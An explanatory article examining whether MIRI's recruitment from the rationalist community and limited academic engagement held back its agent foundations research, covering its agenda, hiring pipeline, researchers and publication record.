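# Did recruiting from the rationalist community and working apart from academia limit MIRI's agent foundations research?

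## What MIRI set out to do and the competing explanations for its slow progress

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. For about a decade it was best known for agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors. MIRI hoped this work would help with the alignment problem, the problem of building a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues goals good for people. By its own account it fell short, and in 2024 it parted with its theory team. People who follow the field disagree about why. Some conclude that the problems are too hard for human beings as they are now. Others point to the people MIRI hired and its weak ties with universities.

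MIRI grew alongside the rationalist community, which formed around the LessWrong website and essays on reasoning by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The organisation's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists building that community among MIRI's main aims from about 2006 to 2012. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation, began as MIRI's rationality programme. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, MIRI gave CFAR substantial early support. In 2018 CFAR's president, Anna Salamon, sat on MIRI's board, and the two organisations ran recruiting programmes together. Complaints that MIRI hired from a narrow pool are based on these ties.

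### From advocacy to mathematics

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. For the next decade it mostly wrote for the public, built a following and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

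In 2013 MIRI took its present name, gave up the conference and the rationality training, and put mathematical research first. MIRI (2013) said it chose this focus partly to attract academic mathematicians, who could take up a precisely stated problem without sharing its views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog. MIRI planned to run small workshops at about $5,000 each and learn from them how to produce results cheaply before committing to new hires. So it did not start out intending to work apart from academic mathematicians.

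The research programme followed in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that testing alone cannot make a very capable system safe, because such a system may find strategies its programmers never imagined. Its designers also need an exact description of the problem the system is solving. Their model was Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but the idea of the tree lets people understand why practical chess programs work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for intelligence in general. (The paper first had another title. MIRI renamed it in 2016 to set it apart from a newer programme, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).)

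MIRI looked for problems that were tractable and "uncrowded", meaning that few other researchers were working on them. A group that picks such problems will have few peers to check its answers, however willing it is to talk to them. But there was still earlier work that MIRI could miss or repeat. Soares and Fallenstein cite research from the 1950s and 1960s on assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and a long philosophical literature on rational choice.

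### The agenda's main problems

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing an elaborate contraption, with one opening where a ball goes in and two where it might come out. Someone who does not know which contraption is inside can use ordinary probability theory. But that theory assumes that a reasoner sees every consequence of what it knows. Since the full blueprint determines where the ball will come out, someone who has it may only assign probabilities of 0 and 1. Yet a person with the blueprint and ten seconds to answer is still unsure. A theory of logical uncertainty would specify what odds that person should give and how to revise them with more thought. MIRI's main answer was logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities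 to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit.

The example for decision theory is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, treats the other player's move as fixed. Defecting then gains a point whatever the other does, so both copies defect and get 1 each. But two copies of the same deterministic program always make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each, and cooperating gets the better one. This is hard to turn into a general rule, because the rule has to specify what would happen if a program took an action that it will not take. The rule also has to cover an opponent that runs the same procedure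 in another programming language, or that matches the program only 98% of the time.

The third problem is self-trust in systems that modify themselves. Suppose a program may replace itself with a more capable version only if it can first prove that the new version will act safely. It cannot check every future move, since a program able to do that would already be as capable as its successor, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. If the successor acts on whatever it can prove in the same formal system, the original must prove that everything provable in that system is true. Löb's theorem rules this out. If a formal system that includes basic arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P" for some statement P, it also proves P. A system that proved that conditional for every P would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So the program cannot endorse a successor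 that reasons exactly as it does, even when nothing is wrong with either of them. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle, and in 2014 they had partial solutions in simplified models.

The agenda also covered agents that are part of the world they reason about, systems that accept correction from their operators, and ways for a machine to learn what people value.

### Changes of direction and MIRI's verdict on itself

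In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, on advanced systems that resemble present-day machine learning, and moved half of its research team onto it. One of the agenda's eight problems was how to make a classifier detect cases that its training data doesn't settle and request clarification. For example, a classifier trained on images of tanks only on cloudy days and empty ground only on sunny days should do this when shown a tank in sunshine. MIRI expected these topics to suit collaboration with machine learning researchers better than logical uncertainty did. That same year, after commissioning expert reviews, Open Philanthropy judged that progress on agent foundations had been relatively limited.

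MIRI made a further change in 2017, which it outlined in its *2018 Update*. Researchers and engineers would build software to test ideas for a new kind of optimisation that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the gradient descent that trains neural networks. MIRI would keep most new results internal. It added that it had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician, but that good engineers could now contribute too.

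Two years later Soares, by then executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory, and added that the work was moving too slowly given how soon general AI might arrive. This assessment applied to the 2017 programme, most of which MIRI never published, rather than to agent foundations as such, though MIRI had described the two as closely continuous. Pessimism deepened in 2022, when Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in a post that *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes as ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

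In its strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI conceded that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress relative to what the problem was likely to require, and it put policy and communications ahead of research. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected it to produce significant results in the time they thought was left. Abram Demski, another member, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured funding.

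Not everyone at MIRI calls this a failure. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and described many of its ideas as foundational to later discussions of agency. The two verdicts are compatible because MIRI's leaders were asking whether the work would solve alignment before dangerous AI arrived. A small theory group can do well by ordinary academic standards and still fall far short of that goal.

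MIRI is now mainly an advocacy and policy organisation. Going into 2026, it had a communications team of about seven and a team working on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, and it was doing a small amount of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Its output in 2026 has included policy memos and AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

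The talent-pool explanation is that MIRI did not hire the people best able to solve the problems. The isolation explanation is that it had too little contact with academic literature, criticism and collaborators. The ability-ceiling explanation is that the problems are too hard for unenhanced humans to solve in the time available. A fourth explanation is that MIRI chose its agenda badly, so that even full solutions would have done little for the safety of real systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers leaned toward this view for the case where deep learning leads to transformative AI within twenty years. The fifth explanation is that too few people worked on the problems for too short a time. According to MIRI's strategy update, the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022 and MIRI made no effort to expand it, which gives this explanation some support.

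Several of these could be true together. They come apart in what one should expect to find on looking further.

| Explanation | What it predicts and the others do not |
|---|---|
| Talent pool | Stronger researchers take up the same problems, with no better outside contacts than MIRI had, and get much further. |
| Isolation | Outside specialists recognise MIRI's results as already known, or find faults that they can easily repair. The same staff do better once they have outside critics. |
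| Ability ceiling | Able, well-connected researchers from different backgrounds work on the problems in numbers and stall as MIRI did. |
| Badly chosen agenda | Researchers solve the problems, and the solutions turn out to be of little use for the AI systems that people build. |
| Too few people, too little time | Results keep coming at a steady rate, and adding more researchers of the same kind brings proportionally more of them. |

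Much of the available evidence fits more than one row. A computer scientist who finds a MIRI paper unimpressive may be reacting to weak mathematics, to ignorance of earlier work, or to a question that seems pointless, so the reviewer's reasons matter more than the verdict. Talent and isolation are especially hard to separate by looking at who was hired, because a mathematician from a strong department has both skill and academic colleagues. Soares's "implementation failures" could cover either. Progress is also hard to define in a pre-paradigmatic field, meaning one whose researchers do not yet agree on its problems, methods or standards of success.

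Unlike the other explanations, the ability ceiling is a claim about people in general, so a single organisation's record cannot establish it without evidence about how others fared.

### Why the cause matters for human enhancement

According to the 2024 strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that humans should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would rather people first pursue human enhancement, for instance by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. MIRI's history looks like evidence for this, since a group devoted to the problem worked on it for years and gave up.

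How strongly MIRI's failure suggests that alignment is beyond unenhanced humans depends on how likely MIRI was to fail anyway. Suppose someone puts the chance that alignment is beyond unenhanced humans at 50%, and that MIRI was certain to fail if it is. If a team like MIRI's had a 30% chance of failing at a problem within human reach, its failure should raise that estimate to about 77%. If the team was so small, narrow or cut off that it had a 90% chance of failing at such a problem, the estimate should rise only to about 53%. These figures are invented, but an unrepresentative team's failure is generally weak evidence about human limits.

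One reader made a similar objection in the comments on the strategy update. By this reader's count, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever come up with original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because of a shared assumption and whose problem looked impossible until someone dropped it. Soares and Yudkowsky can answer that their pessimism rests on the whole field, since MIRI's leaders have long thought that most alignment researchers avoid the core difficulties. But that answer adds little support for a ceiling, because if most researchers have been working on something else, their record is not a test of whether people can solve the core problem.

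If hiring or isolation held the work back, the remedy is to recruit differently and to publish and collaborate more, which would be far quicker than enhancing human intelligence. There is a case for continuing the research even if the plan is enhancement. When MIRI announced the team's departure on LessWrong, one commenter asked why it would not want to hand the enhanced generation as much earlier work as possible. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but considered its existence a net good. Another commenter had wanted the theory kept ready for a period when AI systems could help with it. That idea has become less speculative, since one of MIRI's 2026 memos concerns an internal OpenAI model that autonomously disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. If AI can help with problems of this kind, a limit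 on what people can do unaided would not by itself make enhancement necessary, although someone would still have to judge whether to trust the AI's help.

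## Whom MIRI recruited for theory work and by what routes

Between 2014 and 2017, MIRI recruited about a dozen researchers for its theory work, and a few associates worked with it from outside. The charge that it hired from too narrow a pool therefore concerns a small number of people. MIRI openly discussed the sort of person it wanted to hire, first on LessWrong and then in a long conversation with three of its critics.

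### The olympiad standard

In June 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), published *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, which described the team the institute hoped to build. "Friendly AI" was its name for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial. Members would have to create a lot of mathematics, so they would need to be very good at it, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" (the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils). They should also be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and committed enough to turn down offers from hedge funds or Google. They had to be trustworthy because Muehlhauser expected most of the work to concern AI designs that could do harm if they leaked.

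Muehlhauser thought that almost nobody alive might meet all these conditions, so the institute would have to produce such people itself. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest trait to change, so the institute would start by finding people who had enough of it. It would teach them about AI risk and rationality, and concentrate on the few who became deeply committed to both. It would then pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of those few, try them out for three months, and keep the best.

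Every step after the first removes people for reasons other than mathematical ability. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose 2,000 people have the ability and the institute reaches 500 of them. If one in ten becomes committed and one in five of those passes the tests of character, ten people are left for the trial. Under any such plan, most of the able people drop out before anyone has seen them do research.

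A companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, proposed recruiting at the olympiad and at a programming contest for schools, if the institute could find the money. The institute had already attracted some people of this kind. János Kramár, a visiting fellow in 2010, had a bronze medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad and two top-30 finishes in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Janos Kramar* page.

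Readers of Muehlhauser's post asked why the olympiad mattered so much. Someone writing as a member of the institute replied that it had favoured olympiad winners even before it met Paul Christiano, a research associate with a silver medal. This person asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam, or a perfect score at an early age on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance test. Another commenter answered, "Past achievement in original math research, of course."

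Few young people have research to be judged by, though. A third commenter had heard from members of graduate admissions committees that most research by school pupils and undergraduates is bad. The commenter added that when it is good, it is hard to tell how much the student owes to the adviser who chose the problem. But a critic pointed out that someone whose best result is an olympiad medal needs another five to ten years of learning before doing basic research, and that Putnam winners already have their pick of graduate schools. The reply was that the institute could use those years to interest such people in rationality and existential risk. The institute was thus prepared to pick people for their promise and wait for them to develop, which made a young team likely from the start.

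Christiano wrote that most people at the "medal-winning level" have no medal and some medallists are not at that level, but that until research careers begin, contests give far fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign of ability. Christiano suspected that the institute used the phrase partly because it was vague and partly because it reflected well on the people it already had. Another commenter, an IMO gold medallist, had received no call or email about a project in twenty years and had hardly used mathematics since university. This suggests that nobody was contacting some able people, and that a medal can be a poor guide to what someone will do later.

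Later research gives some support for considering contest medals when recruiting. The economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule compared IMO contestants' scores with their later success as mathematicians. Their plot of points scored against later achievement is close to a straight line, as vEnhance (2018) pointed out in *A few shockingly linear graphs*. But the contestants who became successful mathematicians had also had years of research training, and the plot does not show how medallists do without it.

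A commenter, probably the cryptographer Wei Dai, raised a different objection. The plan seemed to put a team of mathematicians around one philosophically minded researcher, Yudkowsky, and the commenter asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes. The commenter thought that if the institute could not find a second such researcher, it had good reason not to build the team at all.

### The 2013 argument over mathematicians

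On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three sympathetic critics to discuss MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript.

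One of the reasons Muehlhauser gave for the turn to technical research was that it attracted "higher-g thinkers" more easily than strategy work did (*g* is the general factor that psychologists infer from intelligence tests). Muehlhauser wanted the smartest people in the world to work on the technical problems and then to help with strategic questions too. Some workshop participants were about to join a reading group on a draft of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

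Steinhardt found this oversimplified. In MIRI's transcript, Steinhardt said that people have different skills and that mathematicians might not have the best ones for this work. Steinhardt also said that there were whole academic fields MIRI was not engaging with, each of which probably held at least one good idea, and thought Yudkowsky expected too little of statistics. Yudkowsky answered that he liked statistics well enough but did not believe a statistical guarantee would hold when an AI system moved into circumstances unlike those of its tests.

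MIRI's description of its own research partly supports Steinhardt. MIRI regarded the work as theory-heavy computer science with an unusual amount of logic, rather than what a mathematician would call mathematics research. Someone can be brilliant at number theory without having a particular talent for MIRI's kind of work.

MIRI also chose which problems to put forward partly to attract mathematicians. Yudkowsky told the group that the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of trusting a successor that reasons as you do, might never come up in a real AI system, or might have a simple solution that everyone had overlooked. He valued it because it was "crisp", so other people could work on it. Steinhardt had heard this several times and had still thought MIRI considered the obstacle something it had to overcome. If a well-read graduate student in the field had that impression, others probably did too.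 The problem may therefore have attracted some people who were well suited to it but less suited to the work MIRI needed next.

Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English account of a problem, with reasons to care about it, would be enough, because academics are trained to do the formalising. Yudkowsky did not want to count on that, and expected to have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone outside could take it up. This made recruitment slow, because every new problem for outsiders took time from the few people who could prepare it.

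#### What Yudkowsky looked for

Yudkowsky himself wanted people who attack their own ideas as computer security experts do, by asking how a proposal could fail. This standard had little to do with test scores. He said that people who invented schemes for Friendly AI almost never did this, and that he couldn't write the skill down as a set of exercises. He named Benya Fallenstein, who had spent many weeks on the problems, as someone who might be acquiring it.

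None of the three critics accepted this as a measure of other people's talent. Karnofsky said that self-criticism is standard in any field whose members take their subject seriously, and that academics would show it once they took this one seriously. Amodei pointed out that the reasoning was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, whose importance was itself in dispute. Steinhardt said that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people by whether they agreed with things he found obvious, and Yudkowsky granted that it would look that way from outside. Steinhardt also thought that MIRI should look at more general skills and not judge newcomers by their specific proposals during their first hundred hours.

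The last suggestion bears on hiring. An experienced researcher who enters a new field will usually say naive things about it for some weeks. An employer who judges candidates by their early answers will tend to prefer people who have been reading its essays for years, even if the newcomer would do better in the end. The transcript shows that MIRI had heard this warning before it made any of the hires of 2014 and 2015, but it doesn't establish that MIRI turned anyone away on such grounds.

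Karnofsky's main complaint was about scale. He said the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a "self-crafted team", and had to become a field like string theory, with a decentralised community of brilliant academics. Yudkowsky found that attractive but could not see how it would work, because he thought that if everybody knew how to build a safe AI, somebody would already have used the knowledge to build an unsafe one. Muehlhauser was puzzled by the whole argument because he saw engaging academics as a large part of his job. Steinhardt thought the real disagreement was about how to use academics, and about mathematicians versus others.

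Steinhardt returned to the subject with Muehlhauser in January 2014. In notes that MIRI (2014) published, he said that MIRI's trouble reaching other researchers came less from the length of its arguments than from "cultural distance and communication distance". He would have begun the argument with badly engineered software and the growing use of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along those lines and reported that the framing failed to interest some people.

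### The researchers

MIRI added two researchers in 2014 and four in 2015, and two more had signed on by October 2016 (MIRI 2016). In March 2017, it announced that it had hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google (MIRI 2017). According to MIRI's staff biography, Fallenstein has worked on logical uncertainty and on agents that reason about their future selves. Manifund, a project-funding platform, lists Evan Hubinger as a former MIRI research fellow who now works at Anthropic.

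The table lists the main people in rough order of arrival. Where it names no degree, the person's training is unknown and may include one.

| Researcher | Start or role | Training, earlier work and link to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, 2000 | Self-taught, with no university degree |
| Benya Fallenstein | 2014 | Was already working on MIRI's problems in 2013 |
| Nate Soares | 2014 | Software engineer, previously at Microsoft and Google |
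| Patrick LaVictoire | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics and a postdoctoral post |
| Andrew Critch | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics; a co-founder of CFAR |
| Scott Garrabrant | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics |
| Jessica Taylor | 2015 | Master's degree in computer science; led the machine learning agenda from 2016 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | By 2016 | Co-author of the logical induction paper |
| Abram Demski | Signed on in 2016 | Hired mainly for agent foundations |
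| Mihály Bárász | Signed on in 2016 | Hired mainly for agent foundations |
| Sam Eisenstat | 2017 | Studied pure mathematics; came from Google |
| Marcello Herreshoff | 2017 | Came from Google; had worked with Yudkowsky on the Löbian obstacle by 2013 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate | Worked on a theory of agents based on learning theory |
| Ramana Kumar | Research associate | Doctorate in computer science; specialist in software that checks proofs |
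| Evan Hubinger | Research fellow | Was writing a paper on inner alignment with Garrabrant and others in 2018 |

At one point in its Singularity Institute days, MIRI employed nobody with a doctorate, but three of the four people it hired in 2015 had one in mathematics. Although the agent foundations team no longer exists, MIRI's *Team* page still lists some of the fifteen, with Yudkowsky and Soares among the leadership and Eisenstat and Fallenstein under research.

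MIRI's theory staff had fewer academic credentials than the leading figures in logic or mathematics, who have a doctorate, some years of postdoctoral research, and a long run of theorems that other specialists have checked and built on. A few of those figures also have a major prize, such as the Fields Medal in mathematics or the Karp Prize in logic. A reasonable number of MIRI's staff had doctorates, but fewer had done postdoctoral research, with LaVictoire the clear example of someone who had. None had a major prize or had spent decades leading a line of research. The staff who proved logical induction, the team's best-known theorem, did so after MIRI hired them.

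Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, compared its research fellows to full-time faculty and its assistant research fellows, who had terms of one or two years, to postdocs. He was comparing their job security. Most of the research fellows were closer to postdocs in experience.

#### Ability and experience

A list like this mixes evidence of raw ability with evidence of research experience. An olympiad medal or a strong Putnam result is evidence of ability, because the contestant solves hard problems quickly and without help. But somebody else has written those problems and knows that they have short solutions. Research experience teaches people which questions are worth a year of work, what others have already tried, and when to give up. A doctorate is some evidence of both ability and research experience.

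Taylor said in 2016 that the ideal MIRI researcher can think about thorny philosophical problems and break off parts of them to treat mathematically. Taylor's example was logical uncertainty. Researchers started with a vague question about how to reason well when unsure of a mathematical statement. They turned some of their ideas into exact requirements, found methods that met some of these, proved that others could not be met, and eventually met many of them at once. Soares largely agreed, and added that the ideal researcher has a personal view of how to solve the whole alignment problem that holds up under scrutiny, and uses it to choose which problems to work on.

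These demands are very different from the 2012 standard. They concern research judgement, which an employer can hardly assess without watching someone work. They also favour people who have already thought a lot about alignment, and in 2016 most of those people were close to the rationalist community or to effective altruism, a related movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation.

Garrabrant is the strongest evidence in favor of how MIRI chose its researchers. In 2015 Soares, MIRI's research lead, named five large open problems and said that serious progress on any of them within five years would be thrilling. Garrabrant, an early-career mathematician who joined that year, developed logical induction in about a year. Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems and perhaps a third. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the talent-pool explanation,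 which holds that MIRI's researchers weren't good enough to make progress. A more experienced team might still have gone further or chosen other problems.

Credentials can't settle that, because the list contains only people who joined. One would want to compare them with the people MIRI turned down, those who turned MIRI down, and those who never heard of it. A doctorate also doesn't show how well someone works on a question with no agreed standard of success, and the people who are best at that may have ordinary records.

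### From study group to job

Around 2015, a future theory researcher at MIRI would usually start by studying its research guide alone. The guide listed problem areas and the textbooks for them. Understanding one problem well and having a new idea about it was a better sign than mastering the whole guide, which nobody had to do. A doctorate helped because it teaches more mathematics, but MIRI did not require one. Nor did it fill theory posts in the usual way, by advertising and comparing applications.

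The next step might be a MIRIx workshop, where a local group organised by volunteers studied MIRI's problems or did research on them, in a private house if necessary. MIRI paid for expenses such as food and noticed who did well. Outsiders could also submit work to an online research forum, where a post needed two upvotes to appear.

The next step, which was nearly mandatory, was a workshop with MIRI's own staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI paid all costs, including international flights. If both sides were pleased, the candidate might work part-time on MIRI research as a contractor, which could lead to a full-time post. This gradual process, with no fixed length, replaced the three-month trial in the 2012 plan.

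MIRI also recruited through the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which it ran with CFAR. The fifth program took place from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Applications closed on 31 March, and finalists had interviews in the first half of April. Food and lodging were free, but fellows had to stay on site for the whole period and keep it clear of academic and professional deadlines.

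CFAR and MIRI said the programme was meant to improve four things: fellows' understanding of their own thinking, including biases and blind spots; their habit of noticing where an argument fails to connect, above all in predictions about AI; their knowledge of the main positions in AI safety and the reasons for them; and their ability to make progress on open research questions. Fellows also spent several days doing research with MIRI staff. So about half of the stated aims concerned general reasoning, in the style CFAR taught, and the programme gave fellows MIRI's view of the field.

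MIRI and CFAR also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a five-day workshop held about every two months. It was shorter and less mathematical than the summer programme, which was for people drawn to embedded agency, a later name for much of the agent foundations agenda.

At the end of 2018, MIRI advised candidates for theory research to discuss alignment with its staff and others on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical posts, or to join a local MIRIx group (MIRI 2018). It said it then generally hired from the people it had got to know there, on visits, and at events like the summer programme. This is the most direct evidence that the hiring pool was narrow, because it is MIRI's own account of its usual practice.

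The method has some merits. An employer learns more from a week of joint work than from a list of publications, particularly where few publications on the subject exist, and a small organisation has reason to be careful about whom it brings in. The method also gave people without academic standing a chance to join. Someone who comes to a MIRIx group has also shown an interest in the problem, which a research group needs from its members.

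But people mostly entered the pipeline by choice, through places that belonged to the community around MIRI. An established logician with no previous interest in AI risk had little reason to turn up at any of them. With students and teaching duties, the logician would also have found two weeks at Bodega Bay harder to arrange than a recent graduate would, and might not have wanted lessons in rationality. The pipeline could therefore select well among the people who entered it and still miss most of those who might have been good at the work.

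### Engineers and the goal of ten hires

Yudkowsky had once dismissed recruiting from companies such as Google and Intel because he thought their staff were not exceptional enough. He wanted olympiad winners and other young stars, and thought LessWrong was the closest thing possible to an advertisement for the skills he needed. By 2017 MIRI was hiring from Google for its theory team, and its new research programme gave it a reason to look for more programmers.

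In December 2017 MIRI (2017) aimed to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers. It wanted programming ability and "value alignment", meaning agreement with its aims, and said it was generally happy to pay excellent candidates whatever they needed. Its first engineers were Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics, on structures behind a proposed kind of quantum computer, and had spent four years at Google. Tarleton had been lead architect at a search company and had taken part in the first summer fellows programme, so MIRI was also finding engineers through its old route.

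A year later MIRI described its hiring standard as that of a high-end Google programmer. Candidates did not need a doctorate, a machine learning background, research experience, or "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". This was a marked change from 2012, although it applied more to engineers than to theorists. MIRI was still hiring for agent foundations, but "at a much slower pace".

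In late November 2018, almost halfway through the two years, MIRI had a net gain of two research staff. It still thought ten was possible, though ambitious, because of the candidates it was talking to. At about the same time, MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer, and James Payor, who had studied at MIT and won a silver medal in the informatics olympiad. Both posts date from the middle of the period, so neither gives a final count for 2018 and 2019.

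MIRI's earlier growth targets were also modest. In 2016 it planned to reach 13 to 17 researchers in the medium term and then stay at about that size. In 2017 it grew less than it had budgeted for because more research staff left than usual. The theory team was small enough for a few departures to matter a great deal, since people who leave take with them years of experience with problems that hardly anyone else works on.

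MIRI hired slowly because too few people both met its standards and wanted to come, not because it lacked money. Its spending rose from about $2 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in 2018, and it then had roughly a year and a half of reserves. At the end of 2017, it had said that it could expand the research team quickly if it found suitable people.

Many suitable people may have existed while MIRI looked in the wrong places, as the talent-pool explanation holds. Or such people may be very rare everywhere, in which case a wider search would have brought in few more. To find out, MIRI would have had to search seriously among people with no ties to LessWrong, but its theory hires were still mostly people it already knew.

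## How far MIRI published, collaborated and shared its work with academia

A group that hires mostly from its own circle can still publish in outside specialists' journals, write papers with them and ask them to check its proofs. According to the isolation explanation, MIRI did too little of this. It did much more in some years than in others.

### Papers by year and venue

In the *December 2012 Newsletter*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) counted more than 30 research papers by the institute, as well as dozens of articles on LessWrong. MIRI's publication list supports the paper count, with 31 entries up to the end of that year. Most of them concern the strategy and ethics of advanced AI, and only a few, such as Yudkowsky's 2010 working paper *Timeless Decision Theory*, deal with the theory of agents.

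The count below therefore starts in 2013. It uses the same list and MIRI's *Revisions* page, which traces how some papers changed after their release. It includes papers about how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions, model a world it is part of, or trust its successors. It excludes work on accepting correction, learning human values, machine learning and forecasting, as well as tutorials, bibliographies and the abridged version of one paper. Each paper counts once, under the year MIRI lists for it and the most formal type of outlet it reached.

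| Year | Journal | Refereed conference | Workshop or book | Preprint, report or note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 2014 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 2015 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 2016 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2017 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 2 | 29 | 42 |

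The list has no agent foundations papers after 2021. Some entries are hard to classify, so another reader's total for a given year might differ by one or two. Soares said that MIRI put out ten papers directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The rule used here gives nine for the same period.

About a quarter of the papers, 11 out of 42, appeared in a journal or at a refereed conference. The best year was 2015, when five of that year's eight papers did. Four of the eight conference papers went to the annual meeting on artificial general intelligence, which is much smaller than the main AI conferences. The other four went to established conferences on proof-checking software, on logic and rational interaction, on uncertainty in AI, and on the theory of knowledge. Including the topics left out of this count would add a few more, such as a 2018 paper at NeurIPS,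 a leading machine learning conference, on inferring the preferences of irrational agents.

The journals were slow to publish MIRI's work. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources came out as a preprint in 2016 and in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. A paper on decision theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein appeared at a workshop in 2017 and in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. MIRI still lists the third journal paper, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, as forthcoming. By the time journals published this work, MIRI had moved on to the programme it began in 2017, so referees could improve the papers but had little chance to influence what MIRI did next.

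The yearly totals fell from 2013 to 2017 even though MIRI was hiring. This is weak evidence that the team got less done, because many of the 2013 entries are short notes and half the team moved to the machine learning agenda in 2016. MIRI also did much of its work outside papers. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) counted 139 posts by MIRI's researchers and collaborators on its online research forum in 2015. The table lists eight papers for that year.

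### Outside collaborators and events

MIRI had some contact with universities from the start of its research phase. At a meeting in October 2013, Muehlhauser said that technical research got much more traction with academics than work on strategy. According to MIRI's transcript of the meeting, Christiano had just spoken at Harvard about a probabilistic logic that came out of a MIRI workshop, and was writing it up for a journal. MIRI's publication list includes no journal version, only a 2013 draft and Christiano's 2014 technical report.

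Contact with academia grew after Soares became executive director in 2015. That June, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the biggest change would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". MIRI's measures of success included papers in high-prestige venues, papers written with others, and the number of people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result.

In 2015 MIRI held six summer workshops and helped organise a decision theory conference at Cambridge and run a ten-week seminar on AI alignment at the University of California, Berkeley. It began paying its research associates, who were based at other institutions. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman became research advisers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave MIRI $250,000 over three years for agent foundations.

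At the end of that year staff spent a week in Britain exchanging ideas with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to a MIRI newsletter. A colloquium series followed in 2016, and a talk by Russell was among the first recordings MIRI posted (MIRI, 2016). Early in 2017 Soares sat on a safety panel with people from universities, DeepMind and OpenAI, and had a public exchange with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook (MIRI).

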